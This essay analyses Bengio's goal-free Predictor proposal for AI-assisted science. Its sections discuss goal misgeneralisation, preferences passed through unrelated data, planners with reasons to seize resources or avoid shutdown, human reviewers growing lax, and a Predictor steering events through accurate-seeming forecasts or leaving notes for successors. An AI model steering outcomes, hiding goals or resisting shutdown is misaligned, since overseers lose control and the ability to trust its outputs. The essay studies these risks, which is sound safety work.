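The goals an agent learns in a simulator can transfer to the real world along with its skills. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights so that it selects actions that lead to rewarded states, and anyone who copies the weights into a robot copies that tendency too. OpenAI's robot hand, trained in simulation, still tried to turn the cube when the cube was real. SIMA 2 learned to act only in games and research environments, but it could follow instructions to find places in Genie 3's photorealistic streets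 before it had practised there. Its developers hope that such skills will eventually carry over to robots, though this is uncertain. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes the computer scientist Julian Togelius as saying that reality is "both harder and easier than video games." But developers train agents in simulators because they want the behaviour to transfer.

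The goal an agent carries over from the simulator may also differ from the one its developers intended. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. During training, going right had always led to the coin, so the agent could succeed by learning either goal.

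MuZero would be harmless in a robot because it knows only about games. An agent that had learned from an accurate simulation of people and machines would know about them too, so this kind of safety decreases as the simulator becomes more accurate.

### How Bengio's training differs

Bengio's Predictor would also learn inside a computer, partly from simulated data, so he has to explain why the result wouldn't be an agent. Bengio and colleagues (2025) say that the training has no explicit reward signal. They add that the system considers many theories at once, keeps no memory between questions, and answers questions of any type, including ones unrelated to reaching a goal.

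The claim about reward needs qualifying, because the paper's suggested training method, generative flow networks, does use a reward in the technical sense. The paper defines these networks as models that produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. For a theory, the reward is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. The reward therefore depends on how well the theory fits fixed records, not on anything the theory brings about.

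Sampling theories in proportion to their reward also limits the damage from errors. Suppose three theories have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, and an error raises the last reward to 10. A system that maximises reward would switch entirely to the third theory, while one that samples in proportion to reward would choose it 10/19 of the time, or about 53%.

The other differences are less decisive. An agent can pursue a goal while considering several models of the world, as MOReL does. It can also do so if it forgets everything between moves, because its goal is in its weights. According to the paper itself, some dangers of goal-seeking could return, even without a formal reward, if people ask the Scientist AI for plans of action.

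Isolation from the real world doesn't distinguish an agent trained only in a simulator from the Predictor either. Consequence-invariant training, read literally, forbids favouring a model for the effects of its deployed answers, and the agent's training would meet that condition. The requirement that the Bayesian posterior be the only perfect solution to the training objective does rule the agent out. Reinforcement learning favours an action because of the simulated state it leads to, while the Predictor's training should favour an answer only for being close to the correct probability.

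### Keeping the data and discarding the agent

Developers could also let an agent explore a simulator, record everything, delete the agent and use the records to train a predictor that has no goals. Meta trained its *Code World Model* (2025) partly in a similar way, using records of Python programs running and of software agents at work. Meta then trained the model by reinforcement learning, so the final version isn't free of goals, but another developer could leave out that step.

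The predictor should learn what the agent's actions led to without learning to act like the agent. If h is the history so far, a the agent's action and o what happened next, then

log P(a, o | h) = log P(a | h) + log P(o | h, a).

Training on the first term on the right teaches the predictor what the agent would do. Someone could then recreate much of the agent by having the predictor continue one of the agent's records. Training on the second term alone teaches it only what follows from an action. V-JEPA 2-AC learned this way, since it took the operators' actions as input and didn't predict them.

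An agent's preferences can pass to another model through data that seem unrelated to them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect didn't appear when the two had different base models, so the predictor shouldn't start as a copy of the agent.

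With these precautions, a predictor with no goals of its own could learn from actions an agent chose, including failures, in situations that random actions would rarely reach. But an agent trying to win mostly produces records of what happens on the way to winning, so people would have to add other trials, such as ones with actions chosen by coin toss. The records would also contain tricks like the one that stopped the monsters from firing. If each record is labeled with the simulator it came from, the predictor can learn the trick as a fact about that simulator, and engineers can use it to find errors. If no simulator has the right equation for how a wet cup slips, somebody still has to measure a real cup.

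## Experiments chosen by a model and carried out by people

Even if no simulator has the right equation for a wet cup, a model could work out which measurements of real cups would teach it most, and people could make them. In the 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose a research cycle along these lines:

1. The Scientist AI assigns probabilities to competing theories, given the data so far.
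2. A second network, the experiment generator, proposes experiments whose results should help to tell the theories apart.
3. The Scientist AI acts as a guardrail and screens out dangerous or unethical proposals.
4. People carry out or simulate the remaining experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle starts again.

They conclude that scientific research may not need an agent. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, takes nearly the opposite view. He defines an AI scientist as an agent that carries out the whole research cycle, and argues that any break in the cycle turns the system back into a tool, which is why Bengio wants a break.

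### How much an experiment should reveal

The generator needs a way to score experiments. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, give the usual one, the mutual information between the theory and the result:

I(θ; y | x, D) = E[log₂ (p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x, D))]

Here θ is the theory, x the experiment, y its result and D the data so far. E averages over the theories, weighted by their probabilities, and over the results each theory predicts. The answer is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2.

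Suppose Ana has a drooping tomato plant, and thirst and root rot are equally likely causes. If she gives it extra water, it will recover with a probability of 90% if the cause is thirst and 10% if it is rot, which makes 50% overall. If the cause is thirst, the average is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

It is the same if the cause is rot, so the test should provide 0.53 of the 1 bit that Ana lacks.

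| Test | Recovery if thirst | Recovery if rot | Recovery overall | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give extra water | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| Move into the shade | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.03 bits |
| Leave alone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The results of these tests are equally hard to predict, but some tests are much more informative than others because the theories' predictions for them differ more. Ana would need to move at least 19 similar plants into the shade to expect as much information as she would get from watering one.

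The score also depends on which theories are on the list. If the real cause is a virus that Ana hasn't thought of, the watering test may make her confident in the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the Scientist AI every existing scientific theory as a hypothesis. It would then not overlook any theory people had already proposed, but the right one might still be missing.

### Scoring experiments that nobody can list

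Ana can compare her tests by hand, but chemists can't do the same with an estimated 10⁶⁰ possible small molecules. Even scoring one experiment exactly can mean averaging over far too many theories and results. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train a neural network to estimate the score from examples that the Scientist AI makes up:

1. Draw a candidate experiment from the generator.
2. Draw a relevant theory, with more probable theories drawn more often.
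3. Draw a result that this theory predicts for the experiment.
4. Calculate the logarithm in the formula, and train the network to output it from the description of the experiment alone.

For Ana's watering test, the logarithm is 0.85 in 90% of the examples and −2.32 in the other 10%, whether the cause is thirst or rot. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by outputting the average, 0.53. It can learn to do this without adding up every possibility, and before anyone waters a plant.

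The experiment generator would be a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a type of network that Bengio and colleagues also suggest for sampling theories. It would propose more informative experiments more often, rather than always proposing the one with the highest score. Jain and colleagues explain why this variety is useful in drug development. The molecule predicted to bind most tightly to a target protein may also bind to many other proteins and be toxic, and near-copies of it would probably fail in the same way. Variety also helps when a laboratory runs many experiments at once, since similar tests would mostly repeat one another.

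### Is choosing an experiment already acting?

Statisticians often describe this procedure as the behaviour of an agent. For example, Jain and colleagues introduce Bayesian experimental design as a model of a "rational agent" that maximises the expected utility of its experiments. But when utility is information, the calculation doesn't depend on which outcome anyone prefers, so the watering test is worth 0.53 bits whether Ana wants the plant to live or die.

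The generator's training is harder to reconcile with Bengio's rules. It favours experiments based on what people are expected to learn by carrying them out, and that learning is a predicted effect of the generator's output. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues apply consequence-invariant training to predicted effects as well as actual ones, so training the Predictor itself to propose informative experiments would seem to break the rule.

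A separate generator avoids this problem because its scores come from probabilities the Predictor has already learned, and it receives no reward for what happens in the laboratory. However, the 2026 paper's safety theorem covers only the Predictor, so the network that chooses the experiments would need its own safety argument.

### One experiment or a hundred days of them

The argument for safety is strongest when the generator considers only the next experiment. Suppose a laboratory has 100 days and studies a different question each day. With its present instruments, it learns 0.03 bits a day, or 3 bits in total. If it spends the first ten days getting better instruments and then learns 0.53 bits a day, the total is about 48 bits.

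A system that plans all 100 days will propose getting the instruments, but one that scores only the next experiment won't, because getting them reveals nothing that day. Buying a microscope is harmless, but for the same reason the long-term planner can favour taking somebody else's, or stopping people from ending the project on day 50. A long-term planner can therefore have reasons to seek resources and avoid being shut down even if it is interested only in information.

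Rewarding accurate predictions over the long run gives a system an incentive to make the world easier to predict, as Bengio warned. Information gain doesn't reward this, because an experiment whose result is already certain scores zero. But a system might still tamper with its sources of information. Bengio and colleagues would not permit experiments that involve such tampering, and would have the AI treat its own computations as outside the world it is reasoning about.

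A system that looks only one step ahead can miss experiments that are useful only together. Suppose Ana has two seedlings, each equally likely to be a red or a yellow variety, and wants to know whether they match. She needs to see the fruit of both, because seeing only one leaves the odds even. Scoring each observation separately, the system would give both a zero and might never make either one.

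People can solve this by listing the two observations as one experiment. Short combined experiments, which a person can read in full, should give some of the benefit of planning without rewarding a system for gaining resources. Many searches don't need combined experiments. For example, when a gripper's threshold could be any of 1,024 forces, testing the middle remaining value gives the most information at every step, so looking one step ahead is enough to find the fastest method.

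### When the results train the next Predictor

Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that training doesn't reward a Predictor for manipulating future data, because the results of these experiments can enter only the larger dataset for a later run. That is correct for a single run, but over many rounds each Predictor would help choose the data used to train the next, which looks like a feedback loop.

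Part of this loop is harmless. If Ana waters a plant because a network recommended it, the result is as good as if she had decided by coin toss, provided she records everything the recommendation was based on. The mathematics in the 2026 paper includes variables that represent which facts end up in the dataset. It allows the records a Predictor learns from to be affected by an earlier Predictor's answers, but not by its own.

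Errors that successive Predictors share are more worrying. Suppose something in the network's design makes every version underestimate how much there is to learn about drought. The generator then proposes no drought experiments, and the next Predictor has no data to correct the mistake. An error due to chance would probably disappear when developers retrained the network, but this one could last for many rounds even though training never favoured it.

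The loop becomes dangerous if developers also choose between Predictors by the results of their proposals. If a company runs two projects and closes the one whose proposals have led to fewer discoveries, it has done one round of selecting Predictors for their effects on the world. Consequence-invariant training rules this out for future Predictors too, but a company paying for the experiments has an obvious reason to do it and might not think of a budget decision as part of training.

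The rule covers each training run and forbids the most obvious way of linking runs, but the theorem doesn't cover the whole series of runs. It applies to a single Predictor and assumes that nobody has engineered the data to steer the outcome. People could partly remedy this by choosing some of the experiments themselves or picking them at random. If a tenth of the experiments were random, one would eventually test drought.

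### From Adam to the systems of 2026

Machines have been choosing experiments for over 20 years. King's team built Adam, a robot that studied the genes of yeast. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to tell them apart, carried them out and updated the probability of each hypothesis. According to King, it was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. In 2004, his team reported that its method of choosing experiments did about as well as people, and cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

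King now grades such systems from 0 to 5 by how little people need to intervene, not by the quality of the science. Bengio's cycle would be at about level 2, where a system may propose experiments but people select or approve them. At level 3, a system runs experiments itself within limits that people set.

Google's AI co-scientist is a recent example of the division of labour Bengio has in mind. Several language-model agents propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, and people do the laboratory work. In a 2025 test, researchers asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top suggestion matched a result that a group at Imperial College London had found but not yet published, although an earlier paper by the group contained a strong clue. This is evidence that a system can contribute good hypotheses without doing the experiments itself. But the co-scientist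 is made of agents, so it doesn't show that a predictor without goals could do the same.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that is a better guide to what choosing experiments requires. The system keeps a list of possible models, each with a probability, and uses an ordinary calculation to pick the experiment on which their predictions disagree most. It uses a language model only to propose new models, including when the existing ones predict badly, which helps when theories are missing from the list.

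Murphy tested it on simulated chemical reactions, diabetic patients and nerve cells. For each reaction, it had to find a formula for the speed from seven quantities, such as temperature and acidity. It started with three measurements and chose 22 more. Overall it needed fewer experiments than a rival system, LLM-AutoSciLab, to predict new conditions well. These are Murphy's three illustrative reactions after 15 experiments, where an error below 0.05 counts as a pass:

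| Reaction | Model Discovery Agent | LLM-AutoSciLab |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enzyme reaction | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Enzyme reaction with an inhibitor and temperature effects | 0.033 | 0.750 |
| "Fractal" reaction | 0.115 | 0.018 |

In the last reaction, Murphy's system had settled on a formula of the wrong form.

Its choice of experiments explains only part of its success. In the tests with diabetic patients, two of the methods it beat had learned from the experiments it chose, so its advantage over them must have come from its models. Murphy also reports some evidence that experiments chosen for the information they would provide did better than random ones in the tests with chemical reactions.

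Sometimes none of the experiments a model can choose from will distinguish between two explanations. Suppose a patient swallows 100 milligrams of a drug, and the concentration in the blood reaches 2.5 milligrams per litre. Perhaps half the drug was absorbed and spread through 20 litres, or perhaps all of it was absorbed and spread through 40. A larger pill can't show which is right, because doubling the dose doubles the concentration in both cases. Injecting 100 milligrams can, because all of it enters the blood, so the concentration will be 5 milligrams per litre if the volume is 20 litres and 2.5 if it is 40.

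*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a program that detects this situation. It calculates how each unknown number in a model affects the predicted measurements, and looks for combinations of changes to these numbers that would leave every measurement the same. When an agent stops making progress, the program reports whether to keep searching with the present data, run a better experiment of the same kind, or switch to another kind. For a drug model with only oral doses, it correctly recommended adding an injection.

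They also applied the program to DiscoverPhysics, a test in which AI models investigate invented physical worlds. In two of the worlds, an explanation could get full marks only by distinguishing between possibilities that no permitted experiment could tell apart. In those two worlds, all 15 attempts that predicted the motion accurately still failed on the explanation, compared with 5 of 9 such attempts in worlds without this problem.

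In Shetty and Braga-Neto's own simulated world, the agent reached a set depth of understanding in all eight runs when the permitted measurements could reveal the law, and in one of eight when they couldn't. They caution that the successful runs also had a hint in their instructions and that runs shared a memory. The part that diagnoses what is missing contains no language model and has no goals, so a person could use its advice as an agent does.

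### What it costs to keep people involved

The most obvious drawback is delay. Waiting a day for a person adds 7% to the length of a two-week experiment, but makes a one-minute experiment take over 1,400 times as long. People can reduce the delay by approving experiments in batches, but then the result of one experiment can't guide the choice of others in the same batch. In the gripper example, testing one force at a time takes 10 trials and 10 approvals, while testing two batches of 31 forces takes 62 trials but only two approvals.

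Retraining doesn't have to add to the delay each time, because developers can first put new results in the context of the Predictor's next question, as they would with a tool's results.

People can also carry out only a limited number of tests. If AI makes it quicker to come up with hypotheses but not to test them, the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. This makes a good method of choosing experiments more valuable, but it also puts pressure on laboratories to automate the testing. They could do that and still control which experiments are run by having robots carry out a list that people have approved.

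Some skills require faster feedback than this arrangement can provide. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Science Agents* that separating the system that plans from the one that handles the equipment prevents both from learning how experiments feel and look. A plan may specify a stirring speed that splashes the liquid, and a robot that has done a thousand titrations may be no better at them than when it started.

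One system that combines planning with robot control removed dye from waste water, choosing from over 200 million possible conditions. Over 15 rounds without human help, it raised the share of light passing through the water from 82% to 99.7%, which means it left 98.5% less dye.

Chen and colleagues are probably right about manual skill, but this result doesn't show that the planner needed a body. A standard optimisation method chose the conditions from the measured results, and it could have sent the same instructions to a technician. People who carry out a model's experiments already have the manual skills it lacks. If the laboratory records their movements with cameras and force sensors, a later model may learn some of those skills, as V-JEPA 2-AC did from people operating robot arms.

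Human approval may also become a formality. A person who has approved 500 harmless proposals is unlikely to read the next one carefully. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A good guardrail could make this worse, because reviewers would see fewer dangerous proposals and get less practice at spotting them.

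Airports deal with this by adding fake images of weapons to the scans that screeners check. Laboratories could likewise add a few proposals they know are dangerous and measure how many the reviewers catch. But this tests only for known dangers, and even a careful reviewer may be unable to recognise an unfamiliar one.

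## Whether a model that predicts the effects of actions is itself an agent

Careless reviewers are less dangerous if the system that proposes experiments has no goals of its own. None of the evidence so far suggests that a learner needs goals to learn a good world model. But a model that can predict what any action would lead to might already be an agent, or might easily become one. If so, Bengio's Predictor would become less safe as its predictions improved.

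### Definitions of agency and a robot arm

Suppose a cup is to the left of a robot's hand. Given a picture of the scene and a command, "left" or "right", a world model predicts where the hand will end up, but it doesn't move the hand. With a photograph of the hand at the cup as the goal, a planner like V-JEPA 2-AC's can search for the command whose predicted result is closest to that photograph.

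*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists several definitions of an agent and adds a new one. Bengio's 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, gives another, in which agency is a matter of degree.

| An agent is a system that … | World model alone | World model, goal and search |
|---|---|---|
| we understand best as trying to reach an objective | No | Yes |
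| selects actions to maximise a utility | No, it selects no actions | Yes, the utility is closeness to the photograph |
| would act differently if its actions had different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | Yes, if it learns of the change |
| reaches goals in spite of chance and opposition (Bengio) | Zero | Some |

Bengio measures agency by how unlikely random actions are to succeed. In Go, he estimates that about one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and that a game takes about 100 moves. Random play would then win with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is about 664 bits. V-JEPA 2-AC took 18 steps to pick up and place a cup. If one random movement in ten were good enough at each step, the same measure would give about 60 bits.

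Kenton and colleagues' definition is the most useful here because an engineer can test whether a system meets it. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. To test the robot, the engineer swaps two wires so that "left" moves the hand right, and updates the world model with recordings of the new behaviour. Later she disconnects the motor and updates the model again.

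| Wiring | Model's prediction for "left" | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hand moves left | "Left" |
| Swapped | Hand moves right | "Right" |
| Motor disconnected | Hand stays still | No preference |

The planner changes its command because of what the command will do. The model's predictions change too, but they would change in the same way if nobody read them, so they aren't a response to the effects of making predictions. If the engineer freezes the model instead of updating it, its predictions don't change, and the planner keeps choosing "left". The planner therefore passes the test only for changes that its model can take into account.

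The search that separates the two systems fits on one line of Python:

`command = min(commands, key=lambda c: distance(predict(picture, c), goal))`

Judging a system by its parts can therefore be misleading. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a "critic" estimates the reward each action would bring and an "actor" takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic's target is accuracy, so a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world.

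Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether we include the process that made it. Levine gives the example of a thermostat that is wired to an air conditioner and so makes a cold room colder. The thermostat alone fails the test, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the wiring. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen policy from reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent, but the policy together with its training is.

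Bengio's Predictor is supposed to fail the test for agency even when we include its training, and consequence-invariant training comes close to requiring that failure. Kenton and colleagues show why the invariance rule has to cover predicted effects as well as real ones, using a recommender system that learns from a model of its users' clicks. If that model is built from past users' data, the recommender can still adapt to how its recommendations change people's opinions.

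The Predictor arguably has the goal of being accurate, but when its training score depends only on fixed records, changing the world outside doesn't improve that score. If we count the score as part of the world, any trained network and its training together form an agent, since a different scoring rule would have produced different answers.

### Agents need world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a world model. The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states and that the agent fully observes the current one. The world's rules never change, every state can be reached from every other, and there are at least two actions. For every goal made up of at most n sub-goals in order, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

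They extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it chooses. In a simplified version, suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to learn this figure from the agent. She tells it to press the button ten times and choose one of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The agent must show its choice before it starts pressing.

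If k is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect agent chooses "more". If k is 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the agent chooses "at most". The researcher can infer from this switch that the door's probability of opening is about 70%, without looking inside the agent or watching the door.

Longer goals give more precise answers. For a true probability P, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

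√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07 for goals with 101 sub-goals and 0.007 for goals with 10,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on the longer goals must have a model accurate to about 0.02. The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent can do well by knowing which action is more likely to work, without knowing the probabilities.

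A model that predicts the effects of actions need not be an agent. A file listing the true probabilities of every action's effects would contain a perfect world model, but it would have no goal and select no actions. Richens and colleagues point out that planning uses a model and a goal to determine what to do, while their own work infers the model from behaviour and a goal. A model alone doesn't determine behaviour, because a robot that fills cups and one that smashes them could use the same predictions.

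So the theorem implies that developers can't build a capable general agent without a world model, but not that they need an agent to get the model.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor without goals can still change the world, because people act on its predictions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it predicts.

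Suppose a trusted system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the published figure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing.

| Published forecast | Depositors | Actual probability of failure | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stay calm | 10% | 0.09 |
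| 99% | Withdraw their money | 99% | 0.01 |

Both forecasts come true, but the second has a smaller average error because a near-certain event is easier to predict. If developers kept whichever system proved more accurate after release, they would favour the one that ruins the bank, even though nobody wanted that. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish learning how people behave from steering their behaviour.

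Repeated retraining can lead to self-confirming predictions without anyone choosing them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that learn from each new result converge to "stable" predictions, which fit the world that the predictions help to create. Stable predictions aren't necessarily good, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that look for them end up with the largest possible error. A good track record doesn't rule out that a predictor is influencing events, because *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can actively shape events while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the real outcomes.

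Critics of Bengio's 2025 proposal argued that a system that predicts as though it didn't exist will be less accurate, because people are meant to use its answers. They are right about such a system. Suppose a traffic jam is 80% likely if nobody expects it, but a forecast of 50% or more sends enough drivers elsewhere to make it 20% likely. A forecaster that ignored its own influence would publish 80% and be wrong by 60 percentage points.

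The 2026 design avoids this mistake by treating each published answer as an intervention. Before the scaffold releases a probability q, it checks whether

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

that is, whether the Predictor would still give that answer if people had seen it. For the bank, both 10% and 99% pass. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm, which here would be 10%. For the traffic jam, no answer passes. The scaffold can then choose the one with the smallest gap, which is around 50% and still wrong by about 30 points.

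This answers most of the criticism about accuracy, if the Predictor can learn how people respond to its forecasts. The critics are still right that even a successful predictor shapes events. Choosing 10% over 99% saves the bank, and whoever writes the scaffold's rules makes that choice. Many harmless-looking answers could also have a large combined effect, which Bengio and colleagues say developers must check for separately.

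### Adding the goal from outside

Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user can turn a predictor into an agent, and adding the missing line of search code is enough. Their 2026 guarantees don't cover such agents or deliberate misuse. A user might also build an agent without setting out to. One critic imagines someone asking how to cure cancer and receiving a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it.

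Developers also have practical reasons to put the predictor and the policy in one network. *WAMJET* (2026) uses the name "world action model" for a system that predicts both future states and a robot's actions. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a small world action model of about 17 million parameters on recorded actions, without rewards. One branch takes the recorded action and predicts the representation of what follows. The other learns to turn random noise into the recorded action, given a picture of the goal and the time left to reach it. Both branches train the same encoder.

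LeWAM can carry out the second branch's actions directly. It can also use them as an initial plan, predict their results with the first branch, and adjust them to get closer to the goal. Across ten simulated tasks, it succeeded 93.5% of the time when planning, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel, which has no policy and searches from scratch. On four of the tasks, it also produced plans about 32 times as fast.

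Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, describe another model called LeWAM, this one from NVIDIA. They found that a planner does better when it searches through the policy than when it can try any action and exploit the model's errors.

Fu and colleagues' LeWAM learned passively from recordings, but when given a goal image, it selects actions that reach the goal. A model that learns without acting can therefore still be an agent. LeWAM can select actions because its developers trained one branch to output them. They could have left that branch out, but the system would have been somewhat slower and less successful.

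### Could a goal arise inside the Predictor?

Unintended goals are harder to rule out. To predict a chess grandmaster's moves, a network has to work out which moves are good, so it may come to contain something like a planner. This is harmless if the network uses it only to predict the grandmaster, but dangerous if the network uses similar machinery to choose its own answers based on the effects they would have. Behavioural tests may not reveal this because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals. For example, a Predictor that understates a risk might be trying to influence people or might just be mistaken.

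Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to show what consequence-invariance would exclude. A number starts at 0 and goes up or down by one at each step. The probability that it goes up equals the Predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, and accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one. A Predictor with the goal of getting the number to 10 could stay accurate while forecasting 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. Starting from 0, the number would rise by an average of half a point per step and reach 10 after about 20 steps.

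Up and down are mirror images in this world and equally probable beforehand. A consequence-invariant Predictor must treat them alike, so the probabilities it gives "up" at +5 and at −5 must add up to 100%.

| What the forecasts steer towards | Forecast of "up" at −5 | At 0 | At +5 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| +10 or −10, whichever is nearer | 25% | 50% | 75% | Yes |

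The rule prevents steering towards +10 from every starting point, but it allows steering towards 0, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. It also allows the last pattern, which drives the number away from the middle. The protection depends on how many such mirror images the world contains, which Bengio and colleagues haven't analysed. +10 has an obvious mirror image, but it is much harder to find one for "the company buys more computers" that was equally probable beforehand.

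### The bound on dangerous Predictors

A perfect Predictor would be consequence-invariant, but a real one will make errors, and some patterns of error could be dangerous. The main safety theorem limits how often training produces such a Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with releasing nothing. They group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss and prove that, at every step of training,

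P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If the share were one in a trillion and training could multiply it by up to 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether these two numbers are small.

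The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and it would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 in total, for all of them to be seriously harmed. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

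Bengio and colleagues offer this estimate only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But whether errors are independent greatly affects the estimate, and a neural network's errors often have a common cause. If a single mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless, led to all 10,000 misjudgements, and 1% of Predictors had it, the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the share could be much larger than their simple estimates if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises.

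The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. This is a good reason to expect less danger than from reinforcement learning, which can easily find rare behaviour when that behaviour is rewarded. Random play almost never wins at Go, for example, but training that rewards winning easily finds winning play. Even without such a reward, training could favour dangerous Predictors by accident if they shared some feature that helps a network fit the data. Critics also worry that a Predictor might leave "notes" for its successors through events that later enter the training data. Training doesn't reward this either, so it is unlikely, though still possible.

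The argument also assumes that nobody has engineered the prior or the dataset to cause harm, and that the guardrail would keep the whole deployment safe if the Predictor were perfect. It doesn't cover interactions between several Predictors, or hostile questions meant to trick the Predictor. The omission of hostile questions matters if the Predictor has to check a more capable agent, because critics expect that such an agent could fool it.

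Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result that does not require C_bad to be small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, and deploying it becomes as safe as deploying the posterior. But this result does not cover a Predictor whose training stops early, as all real training does.

Nobody can currently calculate C_bad or R_shell for a realistic network. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Dangerous Predictors might still exist even if researchers found none, because a search can easily miss rare ones.
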